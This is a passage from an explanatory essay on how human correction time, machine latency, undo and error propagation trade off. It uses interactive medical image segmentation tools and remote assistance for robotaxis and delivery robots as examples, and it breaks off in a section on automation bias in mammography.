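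Oversimplifying the small network can also increase the number of clicks needed. When Huang and colleagues replaced theirs with a simpler one that just added the clicks to the features, the number rose from 8.3 to 10.7 in a short training run. *Rethinking Interactive Image Segmentation with Low Latency, High Quality, and Diverse Prompts* (Liu, Cho and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar result for its system, SegNext, which represents prompts as a full-size map, as joint encoding does, but combines the map with features that the network computes only once. Without the layers that mix the two, SegNext needed 12.3 clicks instead of 7.2.

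Liu and colleagues also timed several models responding to 256 separate points on one picture, using a professional graphics card. SimpleClick, which uses joint encoding, took 70.5 seconds, or 0.28 seconds per point. SegNext and Meta's original SAM, which both encode the picture once, took 17.6 seconds (0.07 per point) and 7.0 seconds (0.03 per point). Few people click 256 times on a picture, so the test favours encoding once, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge.

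On a set of finely detailed objects, the three models needed almost the same number of clicks to pass an IoU of 0.90 (7.5 for SimpleClick and SAM, 7.2 for SegNext). Further training on similar objects reduced SegNext's count to 5.3. At 3 seconds of human time per click, that reduction saves about 6 seconds. Reducing SimpleClick's latency to SAM's would save less than 2 seconds over the whole image.

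Stored features also make it harder to zoom in. A joint model can crop the image around the object and process the crop in more detail, but an encode-once model has to prepare its features before the person has selected an object. InterFormer can crop the stored features instead, which cuts latency from 0.50 to 0.42 seconds per click but raises the number of clicks from 5.51 to 5.89. If each click takes the person 3 seconds, cropping raises the total time from 19.3 to 20.1 seconds.

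### SLIP and nnInteractive

The most useful comparison of the two designs on medical scans comes from SLIP, a system that Baptiste Podvin, Toby Collins and colleagues at the French surgical institute IRCAD presented in July 2026. According to a summary by PYCAD, a medical imaging site, SLIP cuts the scan into overlapping blocks, encodes each one once and stores the features. After a click, it updates the blocks that contain the click, then works outwards through their neighbours. A small memory of recent blocks helps keep the mask consistent across blocks.

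Across 13 collections of scans, SLIP took an average of 0.06 seconds per simulated click and nnInteractive took 0.31. Over 50 clicks, the total wait was 2.9 seconds with SLIP and 15.2 with nnInteractive. nnInteractive was slightly more accurate for roughly the first 25 clicks and then stopped improving, while SLIP kept improving and finished with a Dice score of 0.90, compared with 0.88 for nnInteractive. A user who stops after ten clicks would get a slightly better mask from nnInteractive but wait about 2.5 seconds longer.

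Three radiographers and three junior surgeons then used both systems, as well as manual tools, on three tasks of 15 cases each. The percentages are the time each system saved compared with manual outlining.

| Task | Time saved with SLIP | Time saved with nnInteractive |
|---|---|---|
| Liver lesions in ultrasound | 79% | 80% |
| Uterus in MRI | 24% | 67% |
| Liver lesions in CT | 62% | 63% |

On the uterus scans, people needed an average of 8.0 clicks with nnInteractive and 36.8 with SLIP, and finished 56% sooner with nnInteractive. If the latencies from the simulated test also applied here, the two tools would take equally long when people spent about 0.01 seconds on each click. People take longer than that, so nnInteractive would finish first. If they spent 3 seconds on each click, nnInteractive could take 11 seconds to respond to each one and still tie with SLIP.

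It might well take that long on a computer without a graphics card. PYCAD reports about 15 seconds per click for nnInteractive on an ordinary processor, compared with 0.12 seconds for SLIP once a graphics card has encoded the scan. With the click counts unchanged, the break-even human time rises to 4 seconds. Someone who spent 3 seconds on each click on such a machine would finish sooner with SLIP, despite needing more than four times as many clicks.

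nnInteractive needed 78% fewer clicks than SLIP but only 56% less time, so each click accounted for about twice as much time. This may be partly because every case takes some time to open and inspect, however many clicks follow. Extra checking may also contribute, since annotators look over the whole updated mask before the next correction, as *TriSegAgent* (2026) notes. A developer who counts only clicks will therefore overestimate the time saved by a tool that needs fewer of them.

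The study doesn't isolate the effect of encoding once, because the two systems learned from different data and SLIP had extra training for the ultrasound task. The study also included no senior radiologists, who might need less time to find each error.

### Undoing a bad click

On the CT liver lesions, the two tools' averages were nearly identical, but their worst cases differed. nnInteractive's mask sometimes spread from the lesion into the healthy liver, and more clicks didn't correct it. Its plugin couldn't undo a bad click, so users had to restart the case, which they did 0.61 times per scan on average. In three cases, the mask kept spreading even after restarts. The slowest case took 49 minutes with nnInteractive and 33 minutes with SLIP. SLIP's users undid 1.23 clicks per scan and had no comparable failures.

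To undo a click fully in nnInteractive, the software would have to restore both the mask and the prompts as they were before the click. Restoring only the mask on the screen isn't enough, because the network also takes the earlier prompts as input. These prompts fade with each interaction, but a bad click still has 35% of its original strength after ten more.

Storing a complete copy after each of 20 clicks on a CT scan takes about 20 gigabytes of memory, according to PYCAD. SLIP changes only some blocks at a time, so it can store just the changes, which take up about 140 megabytes. Undo is a less obvious benefit of encoding once than speed, but the six participants seem to have valued it more, rating reversible prompting 7.0 out of 7 and low latency 6.3.

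The value of undo depends on how often a click does harm and how much work a restart destroys. If one click in 20 ruins the mask, a person who makes eight clicks has a 34% chance of ruining it at least once (1 − 0.95⁸). A bad click loses one round of work with undo, but can lose all the earlier rounds without it, so a person without undo may hesitate to try anything risky late in a case.

But a loss after one click can be temporary, as it was in the search for Hyundai hatchbacks. *Open ultrasound foundation model for robust segmentation and clinical measurement* reports a similar pattern in two older models that started from a box. The first correction lowered MedSAM2's IoU from 71.5% to 68.6% and SAM 2's from 73.1% to 66.6%, but both had recovered by the third. Software that keeps the newer mask after an undo would let the user return to it.

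### Several clicks per update

The person can also make several clicks before asking for a new mask. They then wait less and have fewer intermediate masks to inspect, but they place the later clicks without seeing what the earlier ones changed.

Benenson and colleagues tested this trade-off in simulation before their annotation campaign. About nine clicks spread over two or three rounds produced a better mask than eight or nine clicks in a single round. One click often corrects the whole region around it, so a person who places all nine at once may use several on errors that the first few would have removed. The gains shrank after about 15 clicks, when the model began to limit the mask's quality. The simulation used at most three rounds, so it didn't test whether updating after every click would have been better still.

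At the campaign's speeds of about 8 seconds for the first click in a round and 3 for each further one, nine clicks would take:

| Schedule | Human time | Total with 0.2 s latency | Total with 5 s latency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine rounds of one click | 72 s | 74 s | 117 s |
| Three rounds of three clicks | 42 s | 43 s | 57 s |
| One round of nine clicks | 32 s | 32 s | 37 s |

The first row is probably too high, because a doctor who has just watched the mask change already knows where the other errors are, while the annotators had to look for them from scratch. Grouping clicks should still save some human time when the machine is fast, and much more when it is slow.

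A sensible tool would let the user decide when to update the mask. If the mask has missed three separate tumours, the user can click on all three before updating, because a click on one is unlikely to fix another. If one large edge is wrong, it is better to click once, update, and see how far the mask moves.

Click placement also affects accuracy. In the same simulations, clicks in the middle of an error raised IoU to 80% after three rounds, while clicks on its boundary raised it to 77%. When the simulated clicks missed their targets by a typical distance of 6 pixels, the final IoU fell by 7%. Asking people to click faster can therefore take more time overall, if less accurate clicks lead to extra rounds of correction.

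### Prompts that carry more information

A click marks a single point, while a lasso, a loose loop drawn around the object or the error, also shows roughly how far the region extends. Isensee and colleagues used simulated users to compare prompt types in nnInteractive. Averaged over a series of interactions, the Dice score was 83.4 for the lasso and 71.8 for points. Boxes gave a good first mask but were less useful for corrections, and scribbles overtook them after five interactions.

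Points can also give a poor idea of the object's size. In one scan of an ant, nnInteractive responded to the first point with a mask that was much too small, so the software didn't widen its view. The model captured the larger structure only after two more interactions.

The computer took no longer to process a lasso than a point, so any extra time is spent by the person drawing it. Suppose finding an error takes 6 seconds, clicking a point takes 1 second, drawing a lasso takes 4, and the machine responds in 0.2 seconds. A round then lasts 7.2 seconds with a point and 10.2 with a lasso, so the lasso saves time only if it reduces the number of rounds by more than 29%. The simulated scores suggest that it could, but Isensee and colleagues didn't time people using either.

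The ultrasound paper roughly estimates that a person takes 4 seconds to draw a box and 2 seconds to click. On one group of datasets, its SonoBase model reached an average IoU of 81% after a box and three corrections, which would take 10 seconds of human time. When the model started from a click, it stayed below 80% even after seven corrections, which would take 16 seconds including the initial click.

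A more detailed prompt helps only if the model can use it. Liu and colleagues gave Meta's original SAM one prompt per object on a standard set of photographs. Its average IoU was 49% with a click but 30% with a scribble, which it had not learned to handle. SegNext scored about 74% with either, although it had trained only on clicks. Drawing a scribble for SegNext therefore took more effort than clicking but barely improved the result.

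*ScribblePrompt* (Wong, Rakic and colleagues, 2023) trained a model on simulated scribbles, clicks and boxes, varying the scribbles to imitate different users. In a study with experienced annotators, people took 28% less time with it than with SAM and produced masks with a 15% higher Dice score. The study is stronger evidence than a simulated score because it includes the time people spent drawing. However, it compares two whole systems, so the scribbles may not account for all of the gain.

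The person can also outline a complete slice of a 3D scan. *From Vision to Context* (2026), a review of radiotherapy tools, describes a system for head and neck tumours that learned from such slices. Across 51 patients, its Dice score rose from 0.65 to 0.82 after clinicians outlined three slices over two rounds. Another system, for throat tumours, improved from 0.72 to 0.86 after ten click interactions. The two systems were tested on different patients and started from different scores, so the results don't show whether outlining three slices is better than ten clicks. Outlining a slice also takes much longer than clicking, and the Dice scores don't account for that time.

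### Carrying a correction through the scan

Doctors would often prefer to correct a mistake once and have the software fix the neighbouring slices. Participants in *Interactive deep-learning based interface for brain tumour segmentation* (2026) asked for this. They also wanted the whole outline within a few seconds, because they often need it during a consultation with the patient. Even instant software responses would not achieve that if the doctor had to correct each slice separately.

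IMVS, a system that Reen, Borkar and Mahapatra (2026), in *IMVS*, describe, combines two models. One draws the mask on a single slice and the other, called the tracker, carries the mask to the next slice. They work together as follows:

1. The user starts at a slice where the structure is clearly visible and marks it with scribbles.
2. The slice model draws a mask and adjusts its own parameters to fit the user's corrections.
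3. The tracker, whose parameters never change during use, carries the accepted mask forward, for up to 17 slices.
4. If the mask on a new slice looks wrong, the user corrects it with scribbles. The slice model learns from the correction, and the tracker continues from there.

Nine residents used IMVS and several other tools on eight collections of CT and MRI scans, and moved on when they considered a mask satisfactory. The table shows minutes per scan, with the number of interactions in brackets, for five of the collections.

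| Structure or collection | IMVS | nnInteractive | MedSAM2 | Manual, copying the last slice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liver tumour collection | 3.2 (4) | 3.7 (4) | 4.2 (5) | 47.6 |
| Brain tumours | 2.4 (3) | 2.8 (5) | 3.1 (4) | 35.5 |
| Prostate | 0.5 (2) | 0.7 (3) | 0.9 (3) | 5.4 |
| Healthy abdominal organs in CT | 2.0 (4) | 1.9 (4) | 1.9 (3) | 28.8 |
| Blood vessels in the liver | 10.7 (20) | 11.0 (23) | 11.3 (19) | 61.9 |

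IMVS was the fastest on five of the eight collections, but not by much. One scan from each collection would take a total of 23.1 minutes with IMVS, 24.5 with nnInteractive and 25.9 with MedSAM2. These differences are far smaller than the time any of the three saves over manual work.

The table also gives a more realistic estimate of human time than the usual assumption of a few seconds per click. With IMVS, the residents spent between 14 and 49 seconds per interaction, depending on the collection, presumably much of it scrolling through slices and checking masks. At that pace, saving even one interaction makes up for several seconds of machine latency.

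Reen and colleagues also tested what happens when different parts of the system learn. The last column assumes 3 seconds of human time per interaction.

| Version | Interactions | Reported latency | Dice | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither model learns from corrections | 18 | 4 ms | 0.86 | 54 s |
| Only the slice model learns | 4 | 129 ms | 0.92 | 13 s |
| Both models learn | 8 | 1,857 ms | 0.92 | 39 s |

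The version with the quickest response takes the longest overall and produces the worst mask. The version with the slowest response isn't the best either, because the tracker became less reliable when it also learned. At 30 seconds of human time per interaction, which is closer to what the residents needed, the total times are about 540, 121 and 255 seconds, in the same order.

It is unclear what the latency column measures. Its heading is GPU time, averaged per scan, but the text describes the figures as latency, and another passage gives 15.93 seconds of GPU time per scan for the standard version. If that longer figure is the wait for a whole scan, the standard version would take about 28 seconds in total, still the fastest of the three. If the other versions scale in proportion, the one where both models learn would take over four minutes and become the slowest. The numbers of interactions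 also vary within the paper. In another test, the standard version needed about seven interactions to reach a Dice of 0.90, rather than four to reach 0.92. The standard version probably still ranks first, but the exact savings are uncertain.

### How a carried correction spreads errors

The tracker uses the mask on one slice to draw the mask on the next, so the doctor doesn't have to repeat a correction on each slice. It also carries mistakes forward. If the mask on slice 10 includes a little healthy tissue, the tracker treats that tissue as part of the tumour when it draws the mask on slice 11, and the mask can drift further on every slice after that.

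Reen and colleagues measured the trade-off by changing how many slices the tracker could cover before the user had to step in. Users needed 7.2 interactions per scan with a limit of 5 slices and 4.1 with a limit of 17. But the tracker failed 29% of the time at 17 slices and 55% at 25.

If every slice carried the same independent risk of failure, a 29% failure rate over 17 slices would imply a risk of about 2% per slice. The failure rate over 25 slices would then be about 40%. The observed rate was 55%, which fits the idea that small errors compound. The best limit also depends on the anatomy. The tracker stayed reliable for only four to six slices on the branching blood vessels of the liver, so a single limit for all structures would be too long for vessels or too short for a prostate.

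When the software carries a correction through more slices, the doctor spends less time correcting but has more to check. If she looks only at the last of these slices, she may find a large error without knowing where it began. The software could highlight the slice where the mask's shape or size starts to change abruptly, so she can correct the first bad slice and let the tracker redo the rest.

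### Learning for the next patient

Training the model on corrections to help with later scans doesn't have to slow down the current case, because the training can happen after the doctor has finished.

*BrainIAC* takes a training step after each patient, which reduced the average number of correction clicks on scans of traumatic brain injuries from 10.4 to 6.8 per case and raised the share of cases that reached the target Dice from 40% to 70%. Clicks fell from 6.7 to 3.8 on multiple sclerosis lesions and from 5.5 to 3.4 on strokes. A case that never reached the target counted as 15 clicks, so part of the reduction comes from fewer failures. At 3 seconds per click, 3.6 fewer clicks on a brain injury would still save about 11 seconds, far more than a faster response could save on a system that already answers in 0.2 seconds.

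*CLoPA* (Esmaeili, Tangwiriyasakul and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to nnInteractive. The method waits until a quarter of the scans in a project are finished, then trains a small part of the model on them and repeats this as more scans arrive. The simplest version changes only the parameters that rescale signals inside the network, which make up less than 0.01% of the total. The model still responds to clicks in the same way, so the latency for a given amount of computation doesn't change.

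They tested it on eight tasks with simulated clicks and up to 100 rounds of corrections:

- On whole livers, Dice after the first prompt rose from 0.37 to 0.91, apparently because the model now recognised that it had to zoom out. After 100 rounds, it was 0.97 with or without the training.
- On the hippocampus, a small structure in the brain, 98% of scans had failed to reach the target accuracy. The simplest version cut this to 40%, and a version that also trained the outermost layers cut it to 32%.
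- On liver blood vessels, the share of failures fell from 83% to 12%, but further training brought little more improvement.

For the liver, almost all of the benefit is fewer corrections, since the final mask was already good. For the other two, the training made an unusable tool usable for most scans, which faster responses could not have done. Most of the gain came from the first training session, so a project that is short of computing power could train once and stop. However, the doctors who work on the first quarter of the scans get no benefit, and a hospital that outlines a rare tumour twice a year may never collect enough examples to train on.

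A wrong outline that the model learns from can affect later patients, whereas a tracking error affects only the current scan. The CLoPA tests don't measure this risk, because the model was trained on the collections' reference masks rather than on masks that tired people had accepted. IMVS also carries its slice model over to the next scan, but it limits the damage by keeping some of the model's parameters close to those of an unchanged copy.

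*MEOW* offers a more direct remedy because it can remove what it learned from a particular sample, though someone still has to discover that the sample was wrong. Training in batches, as CLoPA does, leaves time for a second person to check the finished masks before the model learns from them, without making the current patient wait.

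## Correction while the scene is changing

A street scene changes while a person is correcting the system, unlike a CT scan of a liver, which stays the same however long the doctor takes over her next click. A car travelling at 50 km/h moves about 42 metres during a 3-second correction round, so the object a remote worker is looking at may be behind the car before her answer arrives.

Slower machines travel less far while a correction is being made. According to *Woowa Brothers unveils smarter, faster delivery robot* (Ko, 2026), the South Korean company's newest delivery robot has a top speed of 15 km/h. It therefore travels at most 12.5 metres in 3 seconds.

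### How an answer ages

"That dark patch is a puddle" may stay true for hours, "the van is parked" for minutes and "the lane is clear" for a few seconds. If the scene is equally likely to change at every moment, and an answer stays true for m seconds on average, the chance that it is still true after t seconds is

P(still true) = e^(−t/m)

With a 3-second delay, an answer about a gap in traffic that lasts 4 seconds on average has a 47% chance of still being true. For a van that stays 10 minutes on average, the chance is 99.5%. The formula is only a rough guide, since some things, such as traffic lights, change on a schedule. In a moving scene, the stopping rule needs to multiply the expected gain from a round by this chance and account for the harm a stale answer may do.

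An answer is as old as the last image the person saw, however long ago the machine sent its request. For example, a vehicle's request might wait two minutes in a queue before a remote worker answers it. If she watches live video, the wait delays the vehicle but doesn't make her answer any older. If she sees only a still picture from the time of the request, her answer is more than two minutes out of date when she gives it.

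Even live video reaches a remote worker after a delay. In February 2026, US Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies with driverless vehicles how they use remote staff. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from his office, summarises their replies. At Motional, a robotaxi developer, information takes about 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the remote worker and 80 milliseconds to travel back. Even if the worker reacted instantly, the response would reach the vehicle about 0.38 seconds after the scene it was based on. A car at 50 km/h travels about 5.3 metres in that time.

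Markey's staff were particularly worried about Waymo, the largest US robotaxi operator, because about half of its remote workers are in the Philippines. The median one-way delay is 250 milliseconds for them and 150 for those in the United States. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 metres in that extra tenth of a second. A worker who takes 3 seconds to understand the scene adds 30 times as much delay, so a regulator who limited only network latency would leave most of the delay unregulated.

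### From remote driving to later review

Whether a delay matters depends on what the person is doing for the machine.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Delay it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Direct remote driving | steers and brakes over a video link | tenths of a second |
| Advice | supplies a fact or suggests a path while the vehicle drives itself | seconds |
| Stop and wait | answers while the vehicle stands still | minutes, if it has stopped somewhere harmless |
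| Later review | checks recordings after the journey | days or weeks |

Most of the companies avoid remote driving. Aurora's driverless trucks have no function for it (Interiano, 2026, *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*), and five of the other six companies gave Markey similar answers. The exception is Tesla, which allows staff to drive a robotaxi remotely as a last resort, starting from a standstill and at no more than 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), according to its letter to Markey.

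Tesla's speed limit for remote driving makes sense. Markey's office cites research suggesting that a latency of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time, a vehicle travels 4.2 metres at 50 km/h but 1.3 metres at Tesla's limit.

When a person advises the vehicle, it keeps driving itself and decides whether to use the advice. Waymo's staff respond in "a matter of seconds" on average, including network delay. According to Waymo's letter, the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Many corrections therefore arrive too late to be useful, but they do no harm because the car didn't depend on them.

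Motional's cars often stop before asking a remote worker for help. In one example from Motional's letter, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up area, comes to a safe stop and sends the worker a description of the situation with a proposed plan. The worker approves the plan or suggests another, such as two lane changes to get around the blockage. The scene can still change while the worker decides, but the car isn't moving.

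A later review can help the next vehicle, though not the one that made the mistake, and it allows time for a second opinion. Motional uses the plans its staff have reviewed as training data, much as BrainIAC learns from a finished brain scan. The company also provides one of the few public figures on what remote workers deal with. Unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of interactions in 2022 and about 6% by early 2026. These percentages don't show how the total number of interactions changed. It fell by nearly 90% if the number of other requests stayed constant, but may not have fallen at all if they multiplied.

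### Perception questions and driving decisions

A remote worker can help the vehicle with perception, such as by telling it whether something is a puddle, or with a driving decision, such as whether to go round the puddle on the left. Companies call both remote assistance. Waymo's staff do anything from checking whether a cabin is clean to suggesting a path around an obstacle. May Mobility's letter mainly describes decisions, in which the vehicle proposes a manoeuvre outside its pre-approved behaviour and a person approves it or suggests something else.

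All seven companies assured Markey that their vehicles would reject unsafe advice. That is believable for many driving decisions. In a case Waymo describes, a remote worker suggested a route and the car delayed taking it because a cyclist was about to enter the path. The car could detect the cyclist itself, so the worker's suggestion didn't need to account for her.

The same check is much weaker when the person has answered a perception question, because a vehicle that could reliably tell whether the answer was right would have little reason to ask. Markey's office cites a case in which a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the car had relied on incorrect information from a remote worker. Given that information, the car may have assessed passing the bus as safe.

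Markey's office asks whether a slow connection gave the worker an outdated picture. That is possible, but misreading a live picture would have caused the same error, and a faster network wouldn't have prevented that.

One remedy is to require more evidence for one answer than for the other. If a remote worker says that a bus is loading children, the car can act on her answer immediately, because the worst result of a mistake is an unnecessary wait. If she says that it isn't, the car should look for supporting evidence before it moves, such as a folded stop sign or a second worker's opinion. This check lengthens the round only when a wrong answer would be dangerous.

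### Staying safe without an answer

The vehicle has to remain safe even if nobody responds, so it must steer, brake and avoid collisions without waiting for a person. It should usually start slowing down when it sends the request.

Suppose a car at 50 km/h detects a doubtful patch 42 metres ahead and a human's answer takes 3 seconds to arrive. If the car keeps its speed, it reaches the patch just as the answer arrives. If it brakes at a moderate 3 metres per second squared, it stops after 32 metres, 10 metres short of the patch. An unnecessary request then delays the passengers by a few seconds and perhaps annoys the driver behind.

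When an answer arrives, the vehicle also has to check it against the current scene. May Mobility's software blocks commands that have expired. A sensible expiry time depends on the question. "The lane is clear" should expire within a second or two, while "the van is parked" could reasonably last a minute. Zoox acknowledges in its letter that a remote worker may be looking at outdated images. It says its robotaxis won't follow guidance that conflicts with what is actually there, but the school bus case is a reason not to rely on that safeguard alone.

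If no usable answer comes, the vehicle needs to be in a safe stopped state, which the industry calls a minimal risk condition. An Aurora truck, for example, should pull off the freeway if nobody responds to its request. When Motional's remote staff can't resolve a problem, the car stays where it has stopped and the company may send someone to it.

Markey's office objects that this plan assumes the vehicle can find a safe place without the help it has just requested. The objection is strongest for a car that can't interpret the scene on a narrow street, where it may have nowhere to pull over. Stopping there keeps the passengers safe but blocks other traffic, including ambulances. The harm from delay can then rise steeply with every minute, even though nothing is wrong with the car.

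### How often do people help?

Baemin delivery robots in Seoul cover 99.2% of their distance without human help, according to a company statement by Woowa Brothers that news outlets reported in December 2026. The figure does not come from a study. The headline of Lee (2026), *Baemin delivery robots complete 99.2% of journeys without human help*, is misleading because the figure is a share of distance, as the article itself makes clear.

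A robot that drives 2 kilometres and needs help for one 16-metre stretch has covered 99.2% of its route alone. That figure would be the same if every delivery needed such help. A ten-minute wait for help adds nothing to the human share of the distance, because the robot isn't moving.

The fleet drives more than 7,000 kilometres a month, so people were involved in about 56 of them. If the average assisted stretch was 20 metres, operators intervened about 2,800 times a month, or 7 times per hour of operation. If it was 5 metres, they intervened 27 times an hour. One person could handle either load if each request took 30 seconds.

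Woowa's count of remote interventions per delivery is a more useful measure. It has fallen to about an eighth of its initial level, but the company gives neither number. An operator used to watch two or three robots continuously. 변 (2026), in *배민, 로봇 '딜리' 상용화 2년차…라이더 파트너로 키운다*, reports that one person was responsible for more than ten robots by April 2026 and for more than 20 by December.

The company partly credits a new monitoring system, which gives operators a task only when a robot needs help. This is efficient, and average delivery times fell 17% even though average distances rose 17%. But an operator who is no longer watching a robot can't step in when it makes a mistake it doesn't detect. Some of the fall in interventions may therefore reflect fewer chances to intervene rather than fewer errors.

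Rojas (2026) errs in the opposite direction in *A delivery robot completes 99.2 percent of its route alone*. The headline describes staff steering the Seoul robots through every crosswalk, which Woowa's figures don't support. Rojas also reports that Serve Robotics, which has more than 2,000 delivery robots in the United States, cut interventions by a third with a new navigation model. Without the starting rate, we can't tell whether interventions are now rare or still frequent.

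Robotaxi companies are no more open. All seven declined to tell Markey how often interventions occur. May Mobility argued that the numbers aren't comparable between companies, and Waymo argued that the raw number of requests is immaterial because its cars resolve most requests on their own. They have a point, since a total would mix questions about dirty seats with questions about school buses. Publishing a separate rate for each type of request would solve this.

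The number of vehicles per worker doesn't show how often the cars need help either. Waymo has about 70 remote workers on duty for more than 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43. The cars make 400,000 paid trips a week, about 2,400 an hour. If each request took 30 seconds, 70 people working nonstop could answer 8,400 requests an hour, or 3.5 per trip. Waymo's staffing would therefore allow for help on every trip, though the actual rate may be far lower.

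### Asking below a confidence threshold

A machine can keep requests manageable by consulting a person only when its confidence falls below a threshold. In the made-up example below, a fleet's perception system classifies 1,000 objects an hour. Its confidence is calibrated, so it is right 99% of the time when its confidence is 0.99.

| Confidence | Objects per hour | Expected errors |
|---|---|---|
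| 0.99 | 900 | 9 |
| 0.90 | 60 | 6 |
| 0.70 | 30 | 9 |
| 0.50 | 10 | 5 |

If the remote worker is always right, the choice of threshold has these effects:

| Send a request when confidence is below | Requests per hour | Errors missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| (never) | 0 | 29 |
| 0.60 | 10 | 24 |
| 0.80 | 40 | 15 |
| 0.95 | 100 | 9 |
| (always) | 1,000 | 0 |

The first ten requests catch five errors, one for every two requests. Raising the threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 takes ten requests for each additional error caught, and checking the remaining 900 objects takes a hundred for each. The right threshold depends on how much harm a mistake would do, as it did for the puddle and the hole. A fleet should have a higher threshold for a possible child in the road than for a possible plastic bag.

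Overconfidence undermines this scheme. Suppose the system makes the same 29 errors but its confidence never drops below 0.96. With a threshold of 0.95, it sends no requests and misses every error. Because the operators receive no requests, the company may conclude that its vehicles hardly need them.

Calibration can repair this if wrong answers still tend to have lower confidence than right ones, say 0.96 against 0.99. Engineers can then compare confidence with measured accuracy on past cases and raise the threshold. But if right and wrong answers have the same confidence, every threshold selects either all of them or none, as happened with two of the models that diagnosed failed robot grasps.

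An object that the system fails to detect is worse still, because it gets no confidence score at all. If the system never draws a box around a pedestrian, a confidence threshold can't catch the mistake.

Later review can expose both problems. If the fleet in the example sends a random 1% of its most confident answers to a reviewer, she checks nine an hour, and no vehicle has to wait for her. After 100 hours she has checked 900 and should have found about nine errors. If she finds 30, the system is overconfident. To find missed objects, she has to look at whole scenes, not just the boxes the system drew.

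A system can also request human help when its confidence is high. Waymo's cars do this in ambiguous situations as an extra precaution, even when they could handle the situation alone. This protects against some overconfident mistakes, but it takes time from the people who also answer the low-confidence requests.

### Waiting for a person

Requests come at irregular intervals, so a queue can form even when the operator has enough time for all of them. Suppose one operator needs an average of 30 seconds per request and can therefore handle μ = 2 a minute. If λ requests arrive per minute, the mean wait before she starts on a request is

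mean wait = λ / (μ × (μ − λ))

| Requests per minute | Time the operator is busy | Mean wait | Requests that wait over 5 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 0.5 min | 0.3% |
| 1.6 | 80% | 2 min | 11% |
| 1.8 | 90% | 4.5 min | 33% |

Going from 1.6 to 1.8 requests a minute increases the work by an eighth but more than doubles the wait. At 2 requests a minute, the queue keeps growing. The table leaves out the time it takes to answer each request, which adds half a minute on average.

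These numbers hold for a single-server queue with exponential service times. In this model, one person handles requests in order of arrival, requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, no vehicle cancels a request, and handling times are mostly short but occasionally long. If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the mean waits would be half as long. They would also be shorter if vehicles cancelled requests they had resolved alone, as Waymo's apparently often do.

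The queue affects which threshold is best. In the example with 1,000 objects, a threshold of 0.80 leads to 40 requests an hour and a mean wait of 15 seconds, while a threshold of 0.95 leads to 100 requests an hour and a mean wait of 2.5 minutes. The higher threshold catches six more errors, but every request takes much longer, including the urgent ones. A team that sets its threshold by accuracy alone won't notice the delay until the fleet is on the road.

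Vehicles wait much less when they share a pool of operators. If ten operators take requests from a common queue, with ten times as many requests as the busiest case in the table, they are still busy 90% of the time. But the mean wait falls from 4.5 minutes to about 20 seconds, because a vehicle waits only if all ten are occupied. Waymo pools its staff this way. After each answer, they take the next request from any car they are certified to handle.

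Companies have a strong reason to keep these workers busy. Salvador (2026) notes in *Driverless taxis still need workers, and that may shape robotaxi economics* that the driver can account for more than half the cost of a conventional taxi. A robotaxi therefore saves more money when each remote worker supports more vehicles. But the spare capacity that looks wasteful on an ordinary day keeps waits short on a bad one.

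### When every car asks at once

The formula fails when requests have a common cause. If a network fault stops 20 robots at the same moment, a single operator who was idle until then needs ten minutes to answer them all. The average robot waits 4.75 minutes and the last one 9.5. Bursts lengthen waits even when the total workload is modest. If requests still average one a minute but arrive in groups of ten, the mean wait rises from 0.5 minutes to 5.

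A larger pool of operators gives little protection, because the same event can affect the whole fleet. On 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off traffic lights across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. It also acknowledges that a spike in requests created a backlog and that slow responses added to the congestion.

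As a result, at least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters at two fires. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. In a filing to state regulators, San Francisco also complained that its 911 dispatchers faced long waits, presumably when they tried to reach Waymo.

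Several things probably made the queue worse than a burst of requests alone would have. The power cut also disrupted mobile networks (Axios, *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*, 2025), so some cars may have had trouble reaching anyone. Stopped robotaxis blocked other robotaxis. Stanford CIS, a law and technology centre, pointed out that clearing such a jam may mean freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if remote workers treat each car as a separate case. Taking requests in order of arrival is a poor rule here, since one car in front of a fire station can do more harm than 20 in a side street.

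Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like a failure of operational management rather than of the cars' software. That seems right about the driving itself. But the rule for when cars request confirmation is also part of the design, and Waymo had introduced it when its fleet was much smaller. Even if the rule makes each car a little safer, the requests can overwhelm the staff once thousands of cars follow it.

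An operator can respond to a surge by adding staff, taking vehicles off the road or reducing the number of requests. Zoox monitors its remote workers' workload and makes fewer robotaxis available when it gets too high. Waymo paused its service during the power cut, but only after the backlog had formed. It has since begun giving its cars information about regional outages so that they can cross junctions more decisively where the traffic lights are out.

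This will shorten the queue, but it also removes a human check at junctions where a mistake could cause a crash. Whether the change is wise depends on how often a remote worker's answer changed what the car was about to do. Markey asked for that figure, and Waymo declined to give it, calling it a trade secret.

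## Whether people catch the errors they are asked to catch

A correction round can improve an output only if the person notices what is wrong with it. The calculations so far mostly assume that this happens. The doctor saw where her mask stopped short, and the remote worker in the confidence example was always right. In experiments, though, doctors miss many of a machine's errors and correct others only partly.

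Automation bias and anchoring may explain this. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, or to miss what the machine missed. For example, a doctor might approve an outline that leaves out part of the tumour. Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a starting point, even after deciding to move away from it. A doctor might see that the outline is too small and enlarge it, but not enough.

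### Mammograms with misleading suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known experiment on automation bias in radiology. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks, with help from what they believed was an AI system. The suggested ratings were correct for the first ten mammograms, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but wrong for 12 of the other 40.

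| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
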